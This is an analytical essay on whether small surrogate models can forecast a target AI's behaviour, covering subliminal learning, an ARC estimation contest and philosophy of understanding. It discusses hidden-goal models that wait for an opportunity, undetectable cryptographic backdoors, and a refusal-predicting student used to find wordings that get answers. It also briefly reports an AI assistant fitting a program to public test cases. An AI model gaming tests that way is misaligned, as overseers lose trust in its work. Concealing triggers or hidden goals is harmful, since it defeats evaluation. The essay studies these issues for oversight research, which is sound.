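*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) investigated when an open model can stand in for a closed one that researchers cannot inspect. It compared eleven existing models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, without training any of them to imitate another.

Their main dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Across pairs of models, a linear fit to one model's log-odds accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's ($r^2$ = 0.72). They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models' log-odds. The median $r^2$ for these shifts was 0.45, and it fell to 0.17 when they deleted single words.

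So models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. Part of the 0.72 median for predictions came from models agreeing on the correct answer. That median fell to 0.50 among questions whose correct answer was yes and to 0.41 among those whose correct answer was no, while the median for deletions was 0.43 in both groups. Where both models were right, agreement was higher for deletions, with a median of over 0.5 compared with about 0.2 for predictions. High agreement on a mixed set of questions can therefore overstate how well a surrogate tracks the target's confidence on any one type of question.

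The smallest model in the study, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, is the only one that would fit under the 1 per cent cap in the earlier example. It agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. A model of that size therefore seems to be a bad surrogate without distillation, and nearly all its fidelity would have to come from the fitting stage.

A larger surrogate, Qwen 2.5 14B, was better at identifying which passage sentence most influenced GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported the answer. It was right on 82 per cent of those prompts, against 29 per cent by chance, and on 47 per cent of other prompts. Its success rate was no higher on the prompts where it was most confident, so a forecaster could not simply trust its most confident answers.

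In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that a surrogate with high fidelity can miss what makes a network better than simpler models. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula, the surrogate, to the network's outputs. The surrogate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in those outputs. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, an ordinary linear model scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

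The surrogate did well for a forecaster's purposes, because a forecaster wants to predict the network's outputs, not the true costs. The result matters if the test is about abilities that simpler models lack, because those abilities may be in the 8 per cent that the surrogate missed. The surrogate was a linear formula, which is much cruder than a student network, so a student would probably miss less.

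### Rare behaviour

If a target shows some behaviour on a fraction $r$ of inputs, the chance that the behaviour never appears in $n$ random queries is

$$(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}$$

If a behaviour has a rate of one in a million and the forecaster makes 100,000 queries, the chance that the student's training data contain no example is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 per cent. The billion tokens in the earlier worked example amount to a million prompts of 1,000 tokens, which still leaves a 37 per cent chance of no example. The forecaster would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

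One example may not be enough either. Suppose one input in a million makes the target misbehave almost every time, and the student gives that misbehaviour a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence on that input is 4.6, which is very large, but it adds less than five millionths to the average. The ResNet-20 students of Stanton and colleagues had an average divergence of 0.84 on test images. With an average error that large, learning the rare case would barely change the quantity that training minimises.

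A behaviour can also be rare because the target has a tiny chance of producing it in any reply. The target's output probabilities then contain some information about the behaviour even if it never appears in the sampled text, and a student trained on those probabilities could in principle learn it. A forecaster who saves storage by keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position would probably lose that information.

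Forecasters can choose queries that target a failure they suspect. For example, someone who suspects that a model gives dangerous advice under pressure can write thousands of prompts that apply pressure, making the behaviour common enough for a student to learn. This works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

### Changed conditions

Eshbaugh also measured fidelity on inputs unlike the training data. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house-price data, using only districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Within that range, the surrogate accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. The figure was almost the same in the richest tenth of districts but fell to 29 per cent in the poorest tenth. A forecaster could not have worked out from the middle range which end would have the drop.

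Hubinger imagines an extreme case, a model that predicts web text while it waits for an opportunity to pursue another goal. Here that model is target B, and target A is a model that predicts web text and has no other goal. If the training inputs $D$ contain no such opportunity, the two targets give the same outputs on all of them.

Distillation uses only the target's output probabilities on $D$. The training loss is therefore identical for A and B, and the same training procedure with the same random choices produces the same student. When an opportunity does arise, A and B behave differently, but the student makes the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, however high its fidelity was on $D$.

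The argument assumes that A and B match perfectly on $D$. In a real model, a hidden goal might slightly change the output probabilities, and the weights of A and B would differ even if their outputs matched. A forecaster who studied the weights might find this difference, but one who used them only to generate training data for a student would not.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Whoever trains the target, or tampers with its training, can plant one. If the trigger is a random 64-bit string, another random string has about a $5\times10^{-20}$ chance of matching it, so random queries will not find it.

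*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors can evade any practical search, however clever, given standard assumptions in cryptography. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model changes its output. Finding such an input by querying the model would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

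If distilling the altered model gave a noticeably different student from distilling the original, anyone could detect the backdoor by training a student and examining it, which the proof rules out. Any student that a forecaster can build from queries alone in a practical amount of time must therefore behave as if the backdoor did not exist.

Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it. The paper gives a stronger construction for certain learning methods that build on randomly generated features. The person planting the backdoor tampers with the random numbers used in training, which makes the backdoor undetectable even to someone with the full architecture, weights and training data. The proof does not cover large language models in general. It concerns backdoors designed to be undetectable, and cruder ones may be easy to find.

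In Chan's procedure, the developer both trains the target and predicts its behaviour. A developer who planted a backdoor could pass without disclosing it. If an outside attacker planted the backdoor, a developer relying on a student would pass just as easily without knowing it was there.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it tended to prefer owls.

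The original theory relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, $\theta_0$. A simplified version with squared error shows why. Suppose the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and one training step moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is

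$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student's step can never point away from the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. This argument doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights from the teacher's.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can be large but is fragile. They trained students based on Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favoured wolves. Before training, 8.9 per cent of answers named wolves. The share rose to up to 50.4 per cent when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), and to 97.9 per cent when both used a prompt naming ChatGPT. It was only about 13 per cent when they trained with the Qwen prompt but tested with an empty one. The effect also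 disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

Later work weakens the condition about shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small language models, most of them with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did.

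| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
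| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer happened more often than chance in every condition, but it was far stronger between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues found with larger models.

Subliminal learning can help a forecaster, although most discussion treats it as a danger because a developer may pass on a trait without noticing. If the target has a preference that the training data do not show, a student that inherits it will predict the target better than one that does not. A student under a compute cap must be much smaller than the target, so it cannot start from the same weights. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, the 160-million-parameter model passed its preference on to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters,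 but picked up little from any of them.

A student made by cutting down the target keeps some of its weights, so it may inherit more of the target's traits than other students would. These could include a backdoor, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have seen backdoors transfer in this way. A signature-based backdoor could not transfer through queries alone. The forecaster could not tell from the training data which traits had transferred.

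### Which failures lower the score

A test with 10,000 questions and a pass mark of 90 per cent would easily detect the ordinary level of disagreement between a student and its teacher. A student that agreed with its teacher 77 per cent of the time, as the ResNet-20 copies did, would fail, and so would GPT-4o as a predictor of Llama.

A student that agrees with the target on 95 per cent of ordinary questions could get every question in some other category wrong and still pass, provided that category made up no more than about 5 per cent of the test. An examiner who reported only the average score, without a breakdown by category, would miss this failure.

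A student's failures under changed conditions lower its score only if the test includes those conditions. Chan's varied test set would reveal some of these failures, and prompts with a sentence removed might reveal a student that gives the right answers for different reasons. A hidden preference would show up if a question happened to involve it. A later section discusses questions designed to bring out such failures.

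The test is unlikely to detect rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 questions produces it, and a single wrong prediction would lower the student's score by only 0.01 percentage points. Hubinger's model would not lower the score unless the examiner could present an input that the model classified as a real opportunity. A well-hidden backdoor would not lower it either, because the student and the target give the same answers when the trigger is absent.

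## Learned surrogates in a metered contest: the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to check AI systems by analysing their internals, ran a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that receive a neural network's weights and estimate its average outputs under a FLOP budget. The budget covered the compute used to answer but not the compute used for fitting, the same arrangement that lets a student stay under the cap in the earlier worked example. Learned surrogates still did badly in the results that entrants published, mainly because each question used a new network with random weights.

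### The task and the score

Each target is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function). The organisers draw the weights at random from a Gaussian distribution. The inputs $X$ are random too, each a list of $n$ independent standard normal numbers, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. For each neuron $i$ in the last of $L$ layers, the program estimates the mean output

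$$\mu_i=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n)}\left[h_i^{(L)}(X)\right]$$

where $h_i^{(L)}(X)$ is the neuron's output on input $X$. This mean has no exact formula, so the organisers approximate it by running each network on about a billion inputs.

ARC's contest announcement said that ARC eventually wants to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Such a system might recognise test inputs, so running it on many of them might not reveal the answer. ARC began with random networks because methods that work from the weights are hard to design for trained networks, even tiny ones. It hopes to adapt methods for random networks to each successive step of training.

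After a warm-up round, the contest had two phases with prizes.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| FLOP budget per network | $2.72\times10^{11}$ | $2^{41}\approx2.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Runs of the network the budget would buy | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prize money | $50,000 | $100,000 |

One run takes about $2Ln^2$ FLOP, so the budget allowed 65,000 runs in both phases. Unlike Chan's test, the contest let entrants use any method, including sampling (running the network on random inputs and averaging the results). ARC expected the best methods to be "mechanistic", its word for estimates deduced from a network's structure without sampling.

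AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score for each network as

$$s=\text{MSE}\times\max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the final-layer neurons, $C$ is the compute used and $B$ is the budget. Lower scores are better. Using half the budget halves the score, and the discount stops at a tenth of the budget. If a program goes over budget, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros and gives no discount.

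Plain sampling gains nothing from the discount, because halving the number of runs halves the compute but doubles the mean squared error. The score therefore stays the same until compute falls to the 10 per cent floor. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of entrants' write-ups, reports that plain sampling scored about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ in Phase 1. A program with a higher score did worse than running the network and averaging.

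### What the meter leaves out

A software library called flopscope counts the operations a program performs while it answers. Entrants may prepare files in advance. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, submissions must include all weights, lookup tables and precomputed files, because programs have no network access during grading. Flopscope counts the operations a program performs when it uses these files, but not the operations that went into making them.

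At a town hall in July, entrants asked whether they could train an estimator beforehand on sampled data. The organisers confirmed that the rules allowed it, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). This training did not count towards the compute cap because the organisers had no way to track it. They added that a purely learned estimator was less likely to win the prize for explained methods.

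Phase 2 closed several ways of computing outside the meter. In Phase 1, a program could call other software, and the grader counted each second this took as $10^{11}$ FLOP. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) requires all computation to go through flopscope. It bans compiled code, other numerical libraries and parallel threads, and allows 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping.

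Phase 2 still allowed data files, and the rules give weights, lookup tables and precomputed files as examples. If the organisers consider a file "not genuinely data", they may refuse to treat it as data and may disqualify the entry. The announcement does not define that phrase, but the phrase comes shortly after a ban on compiled code "however delivered", so it is probably meant to catch programs disguised as data. A student's weights appear to be acceptable, since weights are one of the listed examples.

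The contest guards against the simplest precomputed file, a table of answers. The public leaderboard used 50 known networks with 256 final-layer neurons each in Phase 1, so an entry could have answered every question by storing 12,800 numbers. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested special treatment of the public set. Jamesrahenry's survey also mentions an entrant who found that GPT 5.5, which was helping with the work, had fitted a program to the public cases. The organisers therefore planned to decide the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody had seen.

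### Separate prizes for scores and explanations

Most of the prize money is awarded on score alone. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists Phase 1 score prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and each was doubled in Phase 2. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models and did not require them to understand the code those models wrote, so an entrant can win a score prize without understanding the program.

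The remaining prizes, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, are for the best "algorithmic contribution". Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the winner is the method that ARC judges to have most improved understanding of the estimation problem. Entrants must explain in writing how their method works, and those who are unsure why their code works should label their explanation as a guess. ARC gives less credit to methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code.

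A forecaster with an opaque student could therefore compete on equal terms for the score prizes, which reward accuracy under metered compute, but would have little chance of the other prize. ARC awards that prize at its discretion, with human readers judging understanding from the write-ups of roughly the ten highest-scoring submissions, possibly more.

### Students trained on part of a network

The following results come from entrants' write-ups and posts about their own programs. *The Compendium* (trim_qewas, 2026), which records several hundred findings from Phase 1, most of them negative, contains the most direct test of student models. trim_qewas's submitted program combined a formula with a small amount of sampling and ranked 66th on the public leaderboard at the Phase 1 deadline.

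A student can help to estimate an average even if it is not a perfect copy. If $f$ is the network's output and $g$ is the student's output on the same input, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}[g]+\mathbb{E}[f-g]$$

When the student takes little compute to run and its outputs are close to the network's, an estimator can use many student runs for the first term and a few network runs for the second. Statisticians call $g$ a control variate. The method saves compute only if finding the average of $g$ takes less compute than finding the average of $f$.

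Trim_qewas tried seven kinds of student. The main target was the second half of the network, from the activations after layer 16 to the final outputs. This looked promising because a linear formula using the layer-16 activations explained 88 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 44 per cent for one using the earliest layer.

The best student was linear, so its average output depended only on the average activations at layer 16. But finding those averages accurately meant running the first half of the network on many inputs, which took as much compute as finding the answer directly. With equal compute, the student was between 1.07 and 2.41 times worse than plain sampling at sample sizes from 4,000 to 200,000.

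More flexible students did worse, and a wide nonlinear one was 200 times worse than the linear student. Trim_qewas attributes this to the way the students were fitted. The errors of a linear least-squares fit average exactly zero over its training data, but training a network by gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. Small errors on individual inputs can then add up to a large error in the mean, which the contest scores. In one experiment, replacing the ReLU with a tiny learned function that had an error of only 0.00019 at each point made the final estimate 600 to 2,400 times worse.

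### Surrogates trained across many networks

Another approach is to train one model on many random networks and include it in the submission, which takes full advantage of the unmetered compute for fitting. Trim_qewas trained a model to predict a low-compute formula's error on a new network. After training on 48 networks, the model's predictions for 12 others had a correlation of 0.0012 with the true errors. Adding its corrections raised the mean squared error from 0.564 to 0.588.

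A correction for a whole network gets only one training example from each network, so forty-eight networks is a very small training set. Trim_qewas had slightly more success with corrections for individual neurons, which were trained on 196,608 examples and improved accuracy on unseen networks by 1 to 2 per cent.

Keenan Pepper, of the company AE Studio, developed the estimator described in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026) with the language models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It starts from an analytic method that carries the means and covariances of the activations from layer to layer, along with some information about how far they depart from a Gaussian distribution. Learned components correct these statistics at each layer. Pepper trained all of these components together, using 499,000 training networks, to reduce the error in the final means. The finished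 estimator predicts those means without running the target network.

The meter leaves out a large amount of computation used in this preparation. Pepper published the training answers, whose noise was about 16 times that of the official reference answers. If both sets came from plain sampling, the answers for each training network took about 60 million runs, and the whole collection took roughly $1.3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, nearly 500 million times the budget for one question.

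Training did improve the estimator. Its mean squared error was 4.8 times lower than when Pepper switched off all the learned components. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because Pepper had trained the analytic part to work with the corrections. The error was about 3.6 times lower than that of a purely analytic version designed to work alone.

The estimator was still worse than sampling. Pepper compared it with quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would. With the same number of FLOP, quasi-Monte Carlo's mean squared error was $3.8\times10^{-6}$ and the estimator's was $1.6\times10^{-5}$, about four times as high. The estimator's contest score was $1.95\times10^{-6}$, three times that of plain sampling.

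The "factor of two" in Pepper's write-up and later summaries is the most that further work on the method could gain. To find this limit, Pepper replaced the estimated means and covariances at every layer with their true values. The error fell to $8.1\times10^{-7}$, which would beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7 for the same arithmetic. Pepper calculated that this would improve the contest score by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0, because both methods were already close to the 10 per cent floor, where using less compute barely improves the score.

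Pepper also found that training had reduced the effect of the largest learned component almost to zero. The component accounted for 61 per cent of the estimator's charged compute, but removing it changed the error by only 0.02 per cent. Pepper discovered this only by testing the submitted version one part at a time. Much smaller components made the useful corrections, and removing one that took 2.3 per cent of the compute made the error 3.5 times larger. A developer can evidently build and train a surrogate without knowing which of its parts reduce its error, even when the surrounding method has a clear mathematical basis.

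### Small learned corrections

Learned components were more useful when they made small adjustments to a strong method. In Phase 1, the strongest published methods relied on sampling with carefully chosen inputs. Several used a set of 66,048 directions, known from geometry, that are spread almost as evenly as possible over a sphere in 256 dimensions. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries. The team's main entry for the score prize combined such a set with an analytic correction with 90 fitted coefficients. According to jamesrahenry's survey, the correction lowered the error by 17.6 per cent.

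The survey describes a similar result from an entrant called mliston, who trained a network of about 52,000 parameters on thousands of random networks to predict the error of an analytic estimate partway through the target network. This reduced the final error by 17 to 19 per cent on networks outside the training set. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) presents another hybrid, which samples through the first 31 layers and then applies a correction trained in advance.

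| Phase 1 method | Score ($\times10^{-7}$) | Learned or fitted part |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 19.5 | Corrections at every layer, trained on 499,000 networks |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | 16.5 | Fitted coefficients |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 | None |
| mliston | 1.3 | Network of 52,000 parameters |
| Team Puffi, score entry | 0.9 | 90 fitted coefficients |

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry, which uses no sampling, scored 18 times worse than the team's sampling-based entry. Sampling did better than both opaque surrogates and methods based on theory, so a good score in Phase 1 was little evidence that an entrant could deduce a network's behaviour from its weights.

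Even the formulas that entrants derived from theory included numbers that nobody could explain. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes a constant of about 0.992. Multiplying one formula's answers by it cut the error to about a third. Different entrants found almost the same value by trial and error, but none could derive it.

### Phase 2 and the final results

The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower because sampling had done so well in Phase 1. ARC's own mechanistic method, described in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, was already more accurate than sampling on wide networks. In a reply to Pepper's forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, Jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with sampling at matched compute. The analytic method had 1.04 times sampling's error at the Phase 1 shape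 and 0.12 times at the Phase 2 shape.

The change reversed the ranking of the methods. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported a score of $5.4\times10^{-9}$ in September, which ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard at the time. 504aldo's program carries the mean, the covariance and a measure of asymmetry from layer to layer, using formulas that ARC's researchers had published. Sampling alone scored about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, more than 200 times worse.

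504aldo also tried learned corrections to the program's output, but they improved it by a factor of only 1.01. The quantities that took little compute had correlations below 0.09 with the remaining error, so they gave a learned correction almost no information about it. Sampling could still help a weaker analytic method. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that mixing 25 per cent of a sampled estimate with 75 per cent of a simple analytic one reduced the error by about a quarter, although the sampled estimate alone was 2.65 times worse than the analytic one.

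504aldo's program depends on a few fitted numbers, including a table of 16 entries that 504aldo estimated from eight public networks. The table let the program approximate a further statistic with almost no extra compute and halved its error. 504aldo could not say why the approximation works. Still, the write-up lists every constant and shows how sensitive the result is to most of them, which would be hard to do for the weights of a large student model.

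Because the code was public, other entrants could also get the same score without doing the analysis. A forum participant counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's submissions under other accounts. 504aldo had released the program for free use and was happy to see it spread. A score therefore reflects the quality of the program, which someone may understand well, though not necessarily the person who submitted it.

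When Phase 2 opened in August, AIcrowd was still re-running Phase 1 entries on private networks. According to an entrant's forum question, winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026. A search in early December found no final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether any winner used a learned component. Jamesrahenry's survey records some metering errors and the removal of two leading Phase 1 scores that no published method could explain. The entrant ednacob then led the public board with a score of $1.8\times10^{-8}$, about a fifth of Team Puffi's, and had not published a method by the time of the survey.

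### Why surrogates did badly

The cap did not cover compute used for fitting, but this helped entrants little because they did not know which networks they would face. A student trained to copy one random network is useless for predicting another. Once a new network's weights arrive, distilling it counts toward the compute cap on answering. Each training example requires a run of the target, and an entrant who has done those runs can average their outputs instead of training a student.

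A surrogate fitted in advance therefore has to work for every network of the same shape and can learn only what those networks have in common. Theory already describes much of this for random Gaussian weights. The remaining effects come from each network's particular weights, and trim_qewas found no low-compute summary of the weights that predicted them. The typical size of the true outputs ranged from 0.50 to 1.36 across networks, while the low-compute formula gave about 0.55 for all of them.

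Random weights are also hard to compress. Trim_qewas tried to simplify each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest patterns. The mean squared error was $6.8\times10^{-7}$ with all 256 patterns and 0.0071 with 224, about 10,000 times higher. Another attempt relied on the fact that a ReLU network applies a linear map to each input, and that the map varies with the input. Replacing the full collection of maps with 64 representative ones recovered 49 per cent of the answer, and using 512 recovered 74 per cent. Trim_qewas estimated that beating the existing formula would require recovering about 99.5 per cent.

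The activations are easier to compress than the weights. The organisers noted at the town hall that activity concentrates in fewer directions as a network gets deeper, and 504aldo reduced compute by storing older information in a smaller space. These savings came from analysing how the network transforms its inputs, and an entrant who reads the weights can get them without training a student.

### A single trained target

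A test of one trained model would give a student several advantages that the contest did not, including that all the fitting compute could go into copying that model. The earlier worked example used $1.43\times10^{20}$ FLOP on a student of a single 70-billion-parameter target. Pepper's training data probably took about the same amount, but it was spread over 499,000 networks, none of which the final evaluation would use.

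Training also gives a network regularities that another model can learn. The student models built by Dong and colleagues and by Ghita and colleagues reproduced much of a larger trained model's behaviour on particular tasks. This shows that trained networks can have simpler approximations of a kind that trim_qewas could not find for random networks, though it does not guarantee a good student at 1 per cent of the target's compute.

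The competing methods would probably be weaker too. Sampling was hard to beat in the contest because entrants could run the target about 65,000 times per question, which a test like Chan's would not allow. Formulas that assume random Gaussian weights would not apply directly to a trained model, and ARC considers good estimation methods for trained networks an unsolved problem. Switching from random to trained targets could therefore make students more accurate and deduction from the weights harder.

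The contest also required far more precision than a typical behavioural test. The most accurate sampling method in jamesrahenry's survey had a mean squared error of $1.5\times10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04 per cent of the size of the outputs. A student with a 1 per cent error would have finished far behind, although most errors of that size would not change the answer on a yes/no test.

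## Whether an accurate opaque student amounts to understanding

The loophole depends on the claim that a forecaster can train an accurate student without understanding the target. Philosophers of science disagree about what understanding requires, and on some accounts such a forecaster would partly understand the target. Most of these philosophers write about scientists who use a neural network to study something else, such as the weather or the brain. In a prediction test, the student corresponds to the scientist's network and the target to the thing under study.

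### Three claims about one student

Suppose the target is a chatbot that refuses some requests, and a forecaster distils it into a small student that predicts only whether the chatbot will refuse. Nobody can explain how the student works, but on new requests like those in its training data, it correctly predicts 95 per cent of the refusals and 95 per cent of the cases where the chatbot answers.

The forecaster can say whether the target will probably refuse a given request and estimate how many of the next million it will refuse. The forecaster can also reword a request in fifty ways and run the student on each version to find the wordings most likely to get an answer. But the student's predictions don't show what the target responds to, which might be the name of a dangerous substance, signs of harmful intent, or a resemblance to examples from its safety training. The forecaster also can't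 say what the 5 per cent of predictions that are wrong have in common without studying them separately.

Someone who says that this amounts to understanding could mean any of three things:

- The forecaster understands the target.
- The student embodies an understanding of the target, even if no person can read it.
- The forecaster and the student understand the target together, although neither does alone.

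Chan's test assesses the developer, so a pass has its intended meaning only if the forecaster understands the target model. The other two claims could be true even if the developer did not know why the model refuses anything.

### Prediction without understanding

The simplest objection is that the forecaster has replaced one black box with another. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) explains why greater accuracy does not remove this problem. One of its cases is the decoder, a program that translates neural activity in the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic limb. A decoder from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction, and it adds up those directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fires. A researcher can see without calculating that if a "down" neuron fires strongly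 and a "left" neuron fires moderately, the cursor will move down and slightly to the left.

Some of that decoder's assumptions are false, and newer decoders based on neural networks outperform older methods. But their builders cannot say even roughly how firing relates to movement. Chirimuuta applies a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The old decoder meets this criterion, but the network does not. Chirimuuta thinks writing out the network's full equation would not help much, because it would have too many terms for anyone to judge by eye.

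The forecaster with the refusal student is in the same position as the builders of the newer decoders, since every prediction requires running the student. A harder test set would not necessarily change this. Chirimuuta describes networks that were trained on retinal cells' responses to random flicker and then predicted the cells' responses to natural scenes fairly well. The networks generalised to new conditions, as Chan's test requires, but their builders still could not say why the cells compute one function rather than another.

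Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out what a person needs in order to understand why something happened. The conditions are meant to fit most existing theories of understanding:

- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event and includes something like a law, cause or mechanism, with no irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
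- The person accepts it.
- The person can reason with it, for example about what would happen if the facts were slightly different.
- The person has good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to a scientist who can train and run a network but knows little about how it works inside. The network's prediction can be written as an argument. For the refusal student, the argument would be that this request contains certain words, that the target refuses requests according to the function the student computes, and that the target will therefore refuse this one. The student's record supports the premise about the function, but that premise includes no cause or mechanism. The function might break down into an explanation, but the forecaster does not know whether it does, and so has no explanation to accept or reason with. Beisbart concludes that scientists in this position typically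 lack explanatory understanding.

One apparent exception is a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from observations of the planets. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the network's builders had already given it Newton's second and third laws and a structure that represented forces between pairs of bodies.

Beisbart leaves open the possibility that a network contains an explanation nobody has found. A scientist might have grounds to believe that it does, much as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address. The refusal student could embody an understanding of the target in this sense, but the forecaster would still not have it. (ARC accepts explanations that no human can follow, a position discussed in a later section.)

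Beisbart also considers a scientist who uses the network itself to work out what would happen in other circumstances. In that case, only the combined system of person and computer could understand, and only if the network contains an explanation. Beisbart regards this system as a different subject from the person whose understanding was in question. A regulator could reasonably draw the same distinction, because the developer alone must decide what to do when the student gives no useful answer.

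### The lookup table

A lookup table that stores the target's answer to every possible question is the extreme case of prediction without understanding. Suppose a test builds its requests from a template with 1,000 substances, 100 actions and 50 settings, or five million combinations in all. A developer could run the target on every combination and record whether it refused as a single bit, which would produce a 625-kilobyte file. The table would answer every test question correctly with almost no compute, but its owner would know nothing about why the target refuses.

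De Regt and Dennis Dieks, whom Chirimuuta cites, similarly argue that an oracle that perfectly predicted every observation would not count as a scientific theory if nobody could grasp how it reached its predictions. If they are right, no level of accuracy is enough for understanding, and capping the compute used to answer does not change that.

Nobody could build a complete table for open-ended requests, because the 32,168-token vocabulary used earlier allows about $10^{90}$ requests of 20 tokens. A student is far smaller than such a table and can answer requests that nobody has put to the target. It can do this only because training has found regularities in the target's behaviour. This difference from a table is the best reason to think that a student might involve some understanding.

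### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, treats this difference as the essence of understanding. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam and would have been lost if they forgot a single step. An experienced logician remembers a few main points and rules, and rebuilds the rest from those. In Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

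Wilkenfeld measures the length of a description with a method from statistics called minimum description length. The total length is

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of a general hypothesis $H$, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. If the target refuses half of all requests, listing its decisions takes one bit per request. Someone who has the refusal student needs to record only its errors, which takes about 0.29 bits per request. But the student itself is part of the description. With 500 million parameters of 16 bits each, it adds 8 billion bits, so using it is shorter than listing the decisions only after about 11 billion requests.

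A one-page written rule might take 24,000 bits. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, recording its errors would take about 0.72 bits per request, and the rule and its errors together would take fewer bits than the plain list after fewer than 90,000 requests. The student would become more compact than the rule only after about 18 billion requests. By this measure, the student is a poor summary of a 10,000-question test, but it could be a good summary of everything a popular chatbot does over several years.

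Even then, the forecaster would have little understanding on Wilkenfeld's account, which counts a description only if a person can use it mentally to reconstruct the information. Wilkenfeld says that a scientist who merely knows which button starts a prediction program does not understand "(much)". The same requirement counts against the claim that the student itself understands, because Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a mental state of persons.

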